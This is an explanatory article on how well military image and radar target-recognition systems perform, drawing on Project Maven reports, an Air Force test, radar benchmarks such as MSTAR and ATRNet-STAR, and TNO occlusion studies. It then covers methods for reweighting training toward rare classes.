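One proposed safeguard is to let autonomous weapons attack only other machines, such as drones. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* that this does not fully solve the problem. If the weapon has incomplete data about a building, it may still attack the people inside. Even under this restriction, the weapon has to recognise whether people are present.

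### Foreseeable failures that nobody can predict

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as it did in testing only if the data it collects are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data used to develop it. Dust, damage, jamming and deception make such data unlikely in battle. The system's operators can therefore be sure that it will sometimes fail, but they cannot list the failures in advance. He calls these failures "known unknowns".

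Popular Science describes an error that people could have anticipated. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the company's video, it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about this error can watch for it. But if an infrared system mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and nobody saw this error in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after an attack.

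Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems differ from other complex weapons because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", in the words of a UNIDIR press release (2021). It is hard to dispute that some failures are inevitable, but that doesn't show how often they happen or that people would make fewer mistakes. Armies already use shells that sometimes fail to explode. They can do so responsibly without knowing which shells will fail, because they can measure how often a batch fails and the rate stays roughly constant. The argument is stronger where there is no stable rate to measure, since an opponent can make last month's error rate useless by changing the mix of inputs.

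Uncertainty about how autonomous systems will fail also affects legal responsibility. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But commanders know that these systems fail, so they could be expected to anticipate some harm without knowing when or how it will happen. Their responsibility then depends on how specific their foresight must be. If they must have foreseen the particular error, almost none of them would be responsible, whereas if a general expectation of errors is enough, using such a weapon could make them responsible for almost any failure. Spazian and colleagues add that a duty to understand and anticipate these systems may place a heavier burden on their users than conventional weapons do.

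### What narrows the gap

Military systems often have an easier task than general image classifiers. A drone may need to recognise a few types of vehicle instead of 1,000 classes, and the Institute for the Study of War finds that machine learning suits such predictable, specific tasks, including following a target that an operator has already chosen. A drone following a target has to locate it but not identify it, so an odd shape matters less. However, a short class list leaves out more of the objects a drone's camera records, such as tractors, so the developer needs an "other" class or a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

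The developer also usually knows the sensor. Knowing an aircraft's height helps determine the size of objects below it, which rules out many wrong answers. Ratches found that recognition worked better from the air than from the ground because the views and backgrounds were simpler. Adding a heat camera can defeat some kinds of paint. Surveillance systems can also look for changes between two images of the same place without identifying what has changed. These advantages are smaller for low-flying drones because they see vehicles from many angles and often through trees.

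Human review can catch errors that the software misses. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that every drone in the war still needed at least one human operator. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet may be able to find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology organisation, said that a human always authorises its strikes. Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force official responsible for battle networks, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that restricting AI to narrow uses helps people check it, because they still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

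Human review helps less when true targets are rare. Suppose a person checks the 2,093 alarms in the launcher example and correctly judges 95% of the launchers and 95% of the other vehicles. The person approves about 90 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so more than half of the approved targets are wrong. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would reduce the approved targets to about 86 launchers and five other vehicles, but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. Both would probably struggle with the same blurred picture or well-made decoy.

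Reviewers also depend on current information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The site had once been part of a military compound. Air Force Times cites preliminary findings that the US military took the coordinates from intelligence it had not updated to show the school. The strike shows that a person who checks a target against the same outdated records as the software may approve the same mistake. It is not evidence that image recognition failed, since former military officials blamed people instead of AI.

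Growing stocks of war footage are the strongest reason to expect the gap to shrink. Ukraine began letting allies train drone software on its battlefield data in March 2026 (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) describes millions of labelled frames that include turtle tanks and camouflaged launchers, which peacetime collections lack. Developers train their models inside a government-controlled system without direct access to the sensitive databases, which eases the problem of secrecy. But the footage mostly shows Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, filmed by Ukrainian drones. An army fighting a different opponent elsewhere may still start with few pictures of that opponent's vehicles.

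## Tests of military recognition systems

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which a target recognition program was correct about 25% of the time while its confidence was about 90%. Armed forces rarely release more detail than this. Researchers who work with public images publish far more, but their results don't cover the systems that armies use.

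### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Simpson's account of the experimental program. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in images that a sensor had taken at an oblique angle. The testers then had it search for several missiles in images that another sensor had taken from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy on these was "maybe about 25 percent".

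If the program's average confidence was 90%, its calibration error was about 65 percentage points. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, an uncorrected ImageNet network had a calibration error of about ten points under a typical distortion. An operator who accepted only answers above 80% confidence would probably have accepted most of the program's mistakes.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He may well be right, since classifiers often stay confident on unfamiliar images. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much of the failure came from the angle.

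The article does not give the accuracy before the change, and it is unclear whether an error meant a missed missile or a misnamed one. The article also omits the number of images, which strongly affects how precise the accuracy estimate is. If the program got 5 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 9% to 49%, compared with 23% to 27% if it got 500 of 2,000 right.

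### Project Maven in the field

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, radar and other data to suggest targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the training data came largely from deserts and that Maven did worse in other surroundings.

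By these figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. The comparison is rough. According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, Maven's developers had trouble measuring it against people because they had no baseline for human accuracy. The developers also argued that Maven was meant to search areas too large for any analyst and pass what it found to a person for checking. For that purpose, separate counts of missed targets and false alarms would be more useful than a single percentage.

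Manson's reporting since then suggests that snow was one of several gaps. She told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble recognising tanks and could not pick out those with their turrets blown off, so analysts couldn't use the algorithms to check whether a strike had destroyed its target. A tank without a turret is a rare example of a common class, like the overturned box truck.

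Some of these gaps closed after the US military collected more satellite images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that engineers retrained the algorithms, in some cases overnight, on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to rise again, but how far they rose is not public. The recovery fits the view that missing training data caused much of the failure, though it does not show how well the retrained algorithms would do in another unfamiliar place.

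The earliest field results appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings was about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, describes early use in Somalia in which more than half of the detections were wrong. The locations differed, and the two figures may also measure different things. For example, if a program finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but only 47% of its detections (80 of 170) are correct.

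Operators in Somalia soon stopped using the Project Maven software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the software analysed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off. At 25 frames a second, a program that recognises a truck in 80% of frames misses it in about five frames every second. Later, at sea, spray on a camera lens could interrupt ship tracking. Tests on single, clear images would not reveal either problem.

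Maven could also detect things that people missed. During a raid in Somalia, it found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In October 2019, during the US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, it detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and left a third without his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

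A test of object recognition would count that detection as correct, because there really was a vehicle. High accuracy on vehicles therefore doesn't mean that a system selects the right targets. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided is still secret, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars. Without that number, outsiders can't work out an error rate per strike.

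There appear to be no public accuracy figures for the current version of Maven. NGA, the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis, describes the system's accuracy as high in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' records requests for years. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a history of Maven's development, omits details of the system because the military still uses it. Most of what the public knows about Maven's failures comes from one reporter's interviews.

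### MSTAR and its backgrounds

Unlike the Air Force test, some published radar experiments change only one condition at a time. For decades, radar researchers relied on MSTAR, the 1995 collection of radar images of military vehicles. They test systems under standard operating conditions, where the training and test images come from similar settings, and under extended operating conditions, where the two sets differ in some way, such as the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the amount of noise.

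The best networks reach nearly 99% accuracy under MSTAR's standard conditions, but these conditions are not very demanding. Most of the public images have a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal) of 15 or 17 degrees, so a network trained at one of these angles is tested on almost the same view. Extended conditions are harder, but researchers have often had to simulate them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATRNet-STAR* that blanking out part of a radar image, a common way to imitate cover, does not reproduce how real cover looks.

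MSTAR's backgrounds may make its scores even less reliable. The vehicles stood on flat grass, mostly at one location, and Liu and colleagues describe a spurious correlation between vehicles and their backgrounds. If all the images of one tank come from the same patch of ground, a network can identify the tank from the ground's radar echo as reliably as from the hull's. This shortcut raises the score on test images from the same patch but fails once the tank moves elsewhere.

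Computer scientists have long told a story in which an army's tank detector learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days. The story is unverified and should not count as evidence.

There is less evidence than one might expect that MSTAR's backgrounds inflate its scores. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two networks on MSTAR images and masked everything outside a central square. The networks did best with a square of 40 by 40 pixels, about the size of a vehicle. Accuracy fell as the square grew to 64, 88 and 128 pixels and included more ground. If the ground had mainly been a helpful shortcut, accuracy should have risen.

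This result suggests that backgrounds lowered these two networks' accuracy more than they raised it. The networks may still have relied partly on the ground as a shortcut, even though they did better without it. A more direct test would hide the vehicle and have the network classify it from the ground alone. With ten vehicle types, accuracy well above 10% would show that the ground contains clues to the vehicle type. Testing the same vehicles on new ground would then show how much the shortcut had raised the original score.

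### New scenes and angles in ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings and flew a drone-mounted radar past them. The work took nearly two years. They then tested ten classification methods on several splits of the data, most of which changed one condition between training and test.

The table shows the highest accuracy any method reached on each split. The last column shows the accuracy of SARATR-X, a network pretrained on unlabelled radar images, which did best when test conditions matched training conditions. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2.5%.

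| Difference between training and test | Training images | Best method (%) | SARATR-X (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 24,361 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Scene: sand and bare soil in training, city, factory and woodland in the test | 19,584 | 33.6 | 19.5 |
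| Side of the vehicle: a 60° range in training, the other 300° in the test | 18,636 | 29.0 | 26.4 |

The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the viewpoint or surroundings were new. The smaller number of training images in the harder splits can explain only a small part of the difference. The splits by polarisation and depression angle have the same number of training images, yet their best scores are more than 40 points apart. In a separate test under similar conditions, which added MSTAR's ten types to the 40, SARATR-X reached 85.2% with only 18,071 training images.

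Accuracy fell steadily as the angle moved away from the training data. ConvNeXt, the best network on the depression-angle split, was trained on images taken at 15 degrees and scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. The change from 15 to 60 degrees is the closest published parallel to the Air Force's switch from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one. The sensors and targets were probably very different, so the similarity between 21% and Simpson's 25% means little. But the experiment shows that a change of angle alone can cause a failure that large.

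The side-view results are less regular. Nine of the ten methods did better on vehicles seen from the side directly opposite the training views than from either neighbouring range of angles. A likely reason is that a long vehicle turned by 180 degrees still lies along the same line in the image. Networks may therefore tolerate some large changes in viewing angle better than smaller ones, so testing only a few angles could give a misleading result.

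SARATR-X had the highest standard score but scored only 19.5% in new scenes. In woodland it scored 2.7%, about the same as guessing. The best method in new scenes was HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its background. It scored 27.6% in woodland, although its standard score was seven points lower than SARATR-X's. This gives some support to the idea that backgrounds mislead networks, but trees also hide vehicles and add their own echoes, so some of the loss in accuracy would remain regardless of what a network had learned about backgrounds.

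Even the 96.4% may be too high an estimate for new images taken under familiar conditions. Liu and colleagues split the images at random, so the training set can include images of the same vehicle in the same place and from almost the same angle as a test image. They also report finding no good method for new scenes and angles, though these results are from 2025 and later methods may do better. The vehicles were civilian, which probably makes little difference to the effect of angle, but the experiment can't show how networks respond to damage or camouflage.

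### Military vehicles behind snow and rain

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well models recognise partly covered military vehicles in ordinary camera pictures in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025). They collected about 50 public pictures of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and covered between 0% and 100% of each test picture in steps of 5%. The grey cover took five forms: small dots for snow, thin streaks for rain, a solid block that slid across the picture, vertical bars, and squares in a grid.

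They summarised the results as relative robustness, which is the average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by the accuracy on clean pictures:

relative robustness = mean accuracy across levels / clean accuracy

A model that loses no accuracy as the cover increases has a relative robustness of 100%. A version of CLIP with no training on the vehicle pictures had a clean accuracy of 55.6% and a relative robustness to snow of 54.0%. After the researchers trained a new output layer on 16 pictures of each vehicle type, clean accuracy rose to 84.0% (88.0% in the paper's abstract), but relative robustness to snow fell to 36.0%.

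The fall looks alarming, but it comes largely from dividing by a higher clean accuracy. Multiplying each pair of figures gives the mean accuracy across snow levels:

before: 55.6% × 0.540 = 30.0%

after: 84.0% × 0.360 = 30.2%

With the abstract's 88.0%, the second figure would be 31.7%. Either way, mean accuracy in snow barely changed. The following table shows the results of the same multiplication for every kind of cover.

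| Training | Clean (%) | Snow (%) | Rain (%) | Sliding block (%) | Bars (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.6 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| New output layer | 84.0 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| All layers | 93.3 | 41.5 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 66.3 |

Training all the layers raised mean accuracy under every kind of cover, although relative robustness to snow fell from 54.0% to 44.5%. Training only the output layer helped much less with snow and rain than with larger patches of cover. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that a network processes fine cover in its early and middle layers, which don't change when only the output layer is trained.

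The means also obscure the fact that the untrained model did better when snow covered 30% of the picture. It was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the model with the new output layer. If some pictures are clear and the rest have 30% snow, the new output layer gives higher accuracy unless more than about 83% of the pictures are snowy. An army might pass that point when fighting through a northern winter, but probably not when fighting all year round.

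A better starting model helped more than training did. The largest version of Meta's Perception Encoder, with no training on the vehicles, scored 88.5% on clean pictures and averaged about 63% across snow levels, over 20 points above the smaller CLIP model with all its layers trained. The original CLIP models scored about 31% to 35% on clean pictures. Some of the improvement could come from the test pictures, which are public and may have been in the newer models' web training data. The largest model has about six times as many weights as the smaller one, so it would be harder to run on a drone.

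The snow was artificial, whereas real snow settles on vehicles, hides their wheels and tracks, and turns the background white. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about why Maven did badly in Ukrainian snow. Each test was run only once, on roughly 30 pictures per type, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

### Accuracy on three videos from Ukraine

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a mid-sized Perception Encoder, without further training, on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. They labelled the pictures by vehicle function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. In van Woerden and colleagues' test, the same model had scored 81.0% on clean pictures of the 18 vehicle types.

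The system was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second, which was of low quality, and 88% on the third. Accuracy over all 289 pictures was about 78%, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the failures on the second video. Pictures from the same video share the weather, the camera and often the vehicle, so three videos are too few to estimate how often footage as difficult as the second occurs.

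Alblas and colleagues wanted to find such weak spots without having someone sort through the errors by hand. Their method looks for slices that nobody has defined in advance:

1. The classifier labels a set of test pictures, and the tester records which answers are right.
2. A vision-language model turns each picture into a vector.
3. The program subtracts the average vector of the picture's class.
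4. A clustering program groups the vectors that remain.
5. A chat model, GPT-5 mini, looks at ten pictures from each group and describes what they share in five words.

The tester then compares the classifier's accuracy across the groups. The subtraction in the third step matters most. It relies on the approximation

picture vector ≈ class vector + surroundings vector

If a class appears in many different surroundings, averaging the vectors of its pictures largely cancels out the effects of the surroundings and leaves a vector for the class alone. Subtracting this average from the vector of a particular picture leaves a vector for that picture's surroundings. Without this step, the program would mostly group the pictures by class, putting trucks with trucks and tanks with tanks.

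The researchers first tried the method on photographs of 93 dog breeds, on which their classifier was 90% accurate. The program found nine groups, including dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows, but more than half of the pictures did not fit into any group. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a group of 14 pictures with blur and cluttered backgrounds. This low score may be due to chance. If the true accuracy for that group were 90%, 14 pictures would give a result this low about 4% of the time, and it could have happened in any of the nine groups.

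The method worked better when the researchers added known problems, such as artificial snow, bars and blur, to the dog pictures. Accuracy dropped to 38%, and the program sorted all the pictures into three groups, with snow and rain in one, most of those with bars in another, and blur and the sliding block in the third. The descriptions were broadly right, although one included the word "indoor" when not all of the pictures were indoors.

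The program grouped the Ukrainian pictures largely by which of the three videos they came from. One group matched the second video almost exactly and had an accuracy of 44%, so the method found the weak spot. But the chat model described that group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor image quality. A tester could have learned more by scoring each video separately. When the researchers added two other collections of military pictures, for a total of 2,197 pictures, most of the 22 groups contained pictures from only one collection, and many descriptions repeated the same words.

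Alblas and colleagues give two reasons why the method worked less well on military pictures. Military vehicles are less common than dogs in the training data of vision-language models, so the models probably represent them less accurately. The vehicles also appear in less varied surroundings. If every picture of an armoured carrier shows a snowy road, the class average includes the snowy road, and subtracting that average removes the surroundings that the program needs to find the group.

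Measurements of the vectors partly support the second reason. For the Ukrainian pictures, 30 independent directions accounted for 90% of the variation between vectors, compared with 140 for the dogs. The number was 99 for the three military collections combined, so mixing sources restored much of the variety, but the program still grouped the pictures mainly by collection. The researchers suggest subtracting the average of each video instead of each class. This would remove what a video's pictures have in common and might expose differences between them, such as vehicles partly hidden by trees.

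## Reweighting training towards rare classes

Once tests show which classes a model often gets wrong, the easiest fix is to retrain it on the same pictures and give the rare classes more influence. Several methods reliably improve accuracy on rare classes this way, though they usually reduce accuracy on common ones. Most don't help with rare cases such as the overturned box truck.

### Resampling and loss weighting

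Suppose the imaginary truck detector has 20 classes and its developer wants them all to count equally. With resampling, the training program fills each place in a batch by picking a class at random and then a picture from that class. Mobile cranes then fill 5% of the places instead of 0.075%. Because the collection has 15 pictures of cranes and 9,000 of box trucks, each crane picture appears 600 times as often as each box truck picture.

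With loss weighting, the batches stay as they are, and the program multiplies each picture's loss by

weight = N / (K × n)

where N is the number of pictures, K the number of classes and n the number of pictures in that class. A crane picture gets a weight of 20,000/(20 × 15), or about 67, and a box truck picture gets about 0.11. Over many batches, the average effect is the same as with resampling, but single batches differ more. About 95% of batches of 64 contain no crane, and the occasional crane then pushes the network very hard. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, warn that such large weights can make training unstable.

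The developer could also balance the classes by keeping only 15 pictures of each. This would discard 8,985 pictures of box trucks, with a 99% chance of losing all six that show overturned ones. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (Lin and Yuan, 2025) gives this loss of information as the main drawback of undersampling.

### Correcting the scores for class frequency

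Logit adjustment corrects the class scores, or logits, directly. After ordinary training, the program subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data:

adjusted score = score − τ × log(class share)

The strength τ is normally 1. Suppose a picture scores 9 for "box truck" and 4 for "mobile crane", and all other classes score far lower. Softmax gives "box truck" a probability of 99.3%. The two classes make up 45% and 0.075% of the training data, and the logarithms of these shares are −0.8 and −7.2. Subtracting the logarithms from the scores gives 9.8 and 11.2, so the answer changes to "mobile crane", with a probability of about 80%. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that the subtraction removes the class frequency from Bayes' rule and keeps the part that measures how well the picture fits the class.

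Balanced softmax, which Ren and colleagues introduced, makes the same correction during training. It computes the loss from

P(class i) = nᵢ exp(sᵢ) / [n₁ exp(s₁) + n₂ exp(s₂) + … + nₖ exp(sₖ)]

where nᵢ is the number of training pictures in class i. Multiplying by nᵢ has the same effect as adding the logarithm of the class share to the score. Ideally, a network trained this way gives the example picture scores of 9.8 and 11.2. Adding the logarithms turns these back into 9 and 4, which fit the uneven training data. Once training is over, the program leaves the logarithms out and uses 9.8 and 11.2.

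*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) treats the two versions as alternatives. Its dataset has 6,472 pictures of the most common species and five pictures of the rarest, so the correction raises the rarest species' score by about 7.2 relative to the most common one's.

Both versions assume that all classes will be equally common in use. A developer who knows the real mix can add the logarithm of each class's share to that class's score. If box trucks make up 45% of the inputs at a site and mobile cranes 1%, the example scores become 9.0 and 6.6, and "box truck" is again the best answer, with a probability of about 92%. This needs no retraining, so an army could repeat it whenever the mix of enemy vehicles changed, provided it knew the new mix.

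### Retraining the last layer

If the classes are balanced throughout training, the network spends less time on the varied pictures of common classes, which also teach it features useful for rare ones. Two-stage training is meant to avoid this. In the first stage, the network learns from all the pictures in their natural proportions. In the second, the developer retrains only the last layer, with the classes balanced. Terven and colleagues credit the method to a 2020 paper by Kang and colleagues, which showed that features learned from uneven data can work well for rare classes once the last layer is rebalanced.

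Their own July 2026 study compared the two losses with and without retraining. In the table, the "many", "medium" and "few" columns cover the head, middle and tail classes of ImageNet-LT.

| Training | Many (%) | Medium (%) | Few (%) | All classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary loss, last layer retrained | 65.2 | 50.5 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| Balanced softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
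| Balanced softmax, last layer retrained | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy doubled on rare classes and fell by 14 percentage points on common ones. Balanced softmax alone gave the best overall accuracy. Retraining the last layer took only 2.8 hours, less than a tenth of the first stage's time, so a developer can easily try it and compare the results.

On Places-LT, retraining after balanced softmax raised accuracy on rare classes from 18.6% to 28.4% and lowered it on common classes from 36.8% to 26.2%. The network was then more accurate on rare classes than on common ones, which suggests that the correction went too far.

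Ren and colleagues warned in 2020 against correcting for class frequency twice, in the batches and in the loss. Correcting twice in the truck detector could give a crane picture 600², or 360,000, times the weight of a box truck picture. The 2023 paper *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 with uneven class sizes. Adding balanced batches to logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on common classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%.

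### The cost when common classes stay common

These benchmarks understate how much reweighting reduces accuracy for many users, because their test sets contain equal numbers of pictures per class. Suppose 75% of the pictures a deployed system receives belong to the "many" classes, 23% to the "medium" ones and 2% to the "few". Overall accuracy would then fall from about 63% with the ordinary loss to 53% with balanced softmax and retraining, based on the figures in the ImageNet-LT table.

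*SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) measured this trade-off on medical images, using test sets that kept the natural mix of common and rare classes. On chest X-rays, logit adjustment raised the average accuracy per class from 13.6% to 24.6% but lowered overall accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, from 41.0% to 22.2%. Both changes were smaller for skin lesions, where average accuracy per class rose from 58.1% to 65.9% and overall accuracy fell from 75.3% to 66.5%. A hospital might accept lower overall accuracy if missing a rare disease does far more harm than a false alarm.

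Combining two classifiers can give a compromise between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class. Chen and Su trained one classifier with logit adjustment and another without it, then combined their scores. The adjusted classifier also used features from the network's second-to-last layer. The combination classified 36.3% of the X-rays correctly and averaged 18.8% per class. The same pretrained network had scored 39.7% and 11.1% on these measures without adjustment, and 19.7% and 20.8% with it.

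### Recent gains and pretrained models

Some newer methods improve accuracy on rare classes without losing accuracy on common ones, because they also change how the network learns its features. In *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the features for rare classes improved until about the 120th pass through the data when training with an existing method, and then got worse. Their method therefore stores the network weights that suited each class best and adds a penalty if the weights move too far from them. On ImageNet-LT, without outside data, it scored 69.7% on classes with many pictures, 56.0% on the middle group and 38.6% on classes with few. Balanced softmax with the same type of network scored 62.2%, 48.8% and 29.8%.

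In *VICAL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the predictions of a network's three branches and train each branch to predict consistently when an image is altered. On iNaturalist, their method scored 75.5% on species with many images, 78.1% on the middle group and 77.3% on species with few. Earlier methods often gave the branches different values of τ, so that one favoured common classes and another rare ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this made the branches' predictions more varied but did not improve the accuracy of their average.

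The next table compares overall accuracy for last-layer retraining, as listed by Chen and Su, with two results from 2026.

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining, 2020 (%) | Zhu and colleagues, no outside data (%) | *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation*, starting from CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 47.3 | 62.9 | 78.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 65.2 | 77.5 | 81.2 |

By this rough comparison, pretraining accounts for about half of the gain on ImageNet-LT and less than a quarter on iNaturalist. Differences in network design probably explain only part of the jump on ImageNet-LT. LiVT, a transformer trained without a pretrained foundation model, scored 60.9% there, while the leading CLIP-based models, also transformers, score above 77%.

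*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) leaves CLIP-based methods out of its comparisons because CLIP has already seen many examples of the rare classes. A developer who only wants a working truck detector has no such reason to avoid CLIP.

Pretraining helps less when the new images don't look like web photographs. On chest X-rays, Chen and Su's CLIP-based network did slightly worse than a smaller network trained from scratch, both with and without logit adjustment. It did better on images of skin lesions, which are ordinary colour photographs. Radar and thermal images of vehicles may be more like the X-rays.

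### Where class weights stop helping

Loss weights can lose their effect in a large network that classifies all its training images correctly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the loss differently for the two classes. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but this effect faded as training continued. Weight decay and batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside a network) restored some of the effect, but dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) did not.

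The logarithmic loss helps to explain why. For a picture that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by 600 gives

600 × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 6.4))

because the logarithm of 600 is about 6.4. The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift of 6.4 in the margin. This matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they have grown to 100. The logarithms in balanced softmax are also fixed shifts, so they should fade in the same way if scores can grow without limit. In Terven and colleagues' networks, scores can't go beyond 30 in either direction, which may be one reason why their correction keeps working.

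A second limit is that repeating the 15 crane pictures adds no variety, such as a crane seen from a new angle. If most of them were taken at building sites, repeating them also strengthens the link between cranes and scaffolding. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation* offers some evidence of this problem. It compared two networks, one trained on all of CIFAR-100 and the other on the uneven version, using heat maps of the image regions behind each answer. The maps were similar for common classes but differed far more for rare ones. In one example, a network that was supposed to recognise a speedboat relied mostly on the sea around it.

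Too little variety in the training pictures probably also explains much of the gap that remains after the correction. Chen, Liu and colleagues' model still scored 31 points lower on rare classes than on common ones, on a test set where frequency gives no class an advantage. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the pictures of a class look the same in training and in use. A handful of training pictures can't represent the full range of what the class will look like in use.

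Class weights also can't help with rare cases in a common class, and they can make the model worse at them. The six overturned box trucks get the same weight of 0.11 as the upright ones, so each counts only a ninth as much as before. Logit adjustment has a similar effect. If an overturned box truck scores 9 for "box truck" and 4 for "mobile crane", logit adjustment changes the correct answer to "mobile crane".

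### Training for the worst group

To give the overturned trucks more influence, the program has to know which pictures they are. In group-based worst-case training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, the developer divides the training pictures into groups, such as upright and overturned box trucks. The program then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

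worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Suppose the average loss is 0.02 on the 8,994 upright box trucks and 2.5 on the six overturned ones. The average over all 9,000 is about 0.022, which looks excellent, but the worst-group loss is 2.5.

Switching abruptly between groups would make training erratic, so the program gives each group a weight and adjusts it gradually. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small number, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. If both groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1 and the losses don't change, the overturned trucks have about 92% of the total weight after ten steps. As the network gets better at recognising them, their loss falls and their weight grows more slowly.

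Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested this method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. With ordinary settings it often failed, because a large network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, even those where the network does badly on new examples. Combining the method with much stronger weight decay or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high. The smallest group in the image data had 56 training pictures, so these results are weak evidence about how the method would work for a group of six.

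*Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The methods improved results for class imbalance and spurious correlation, but not for attribute imbalance, the category that includes the overturned box truck.

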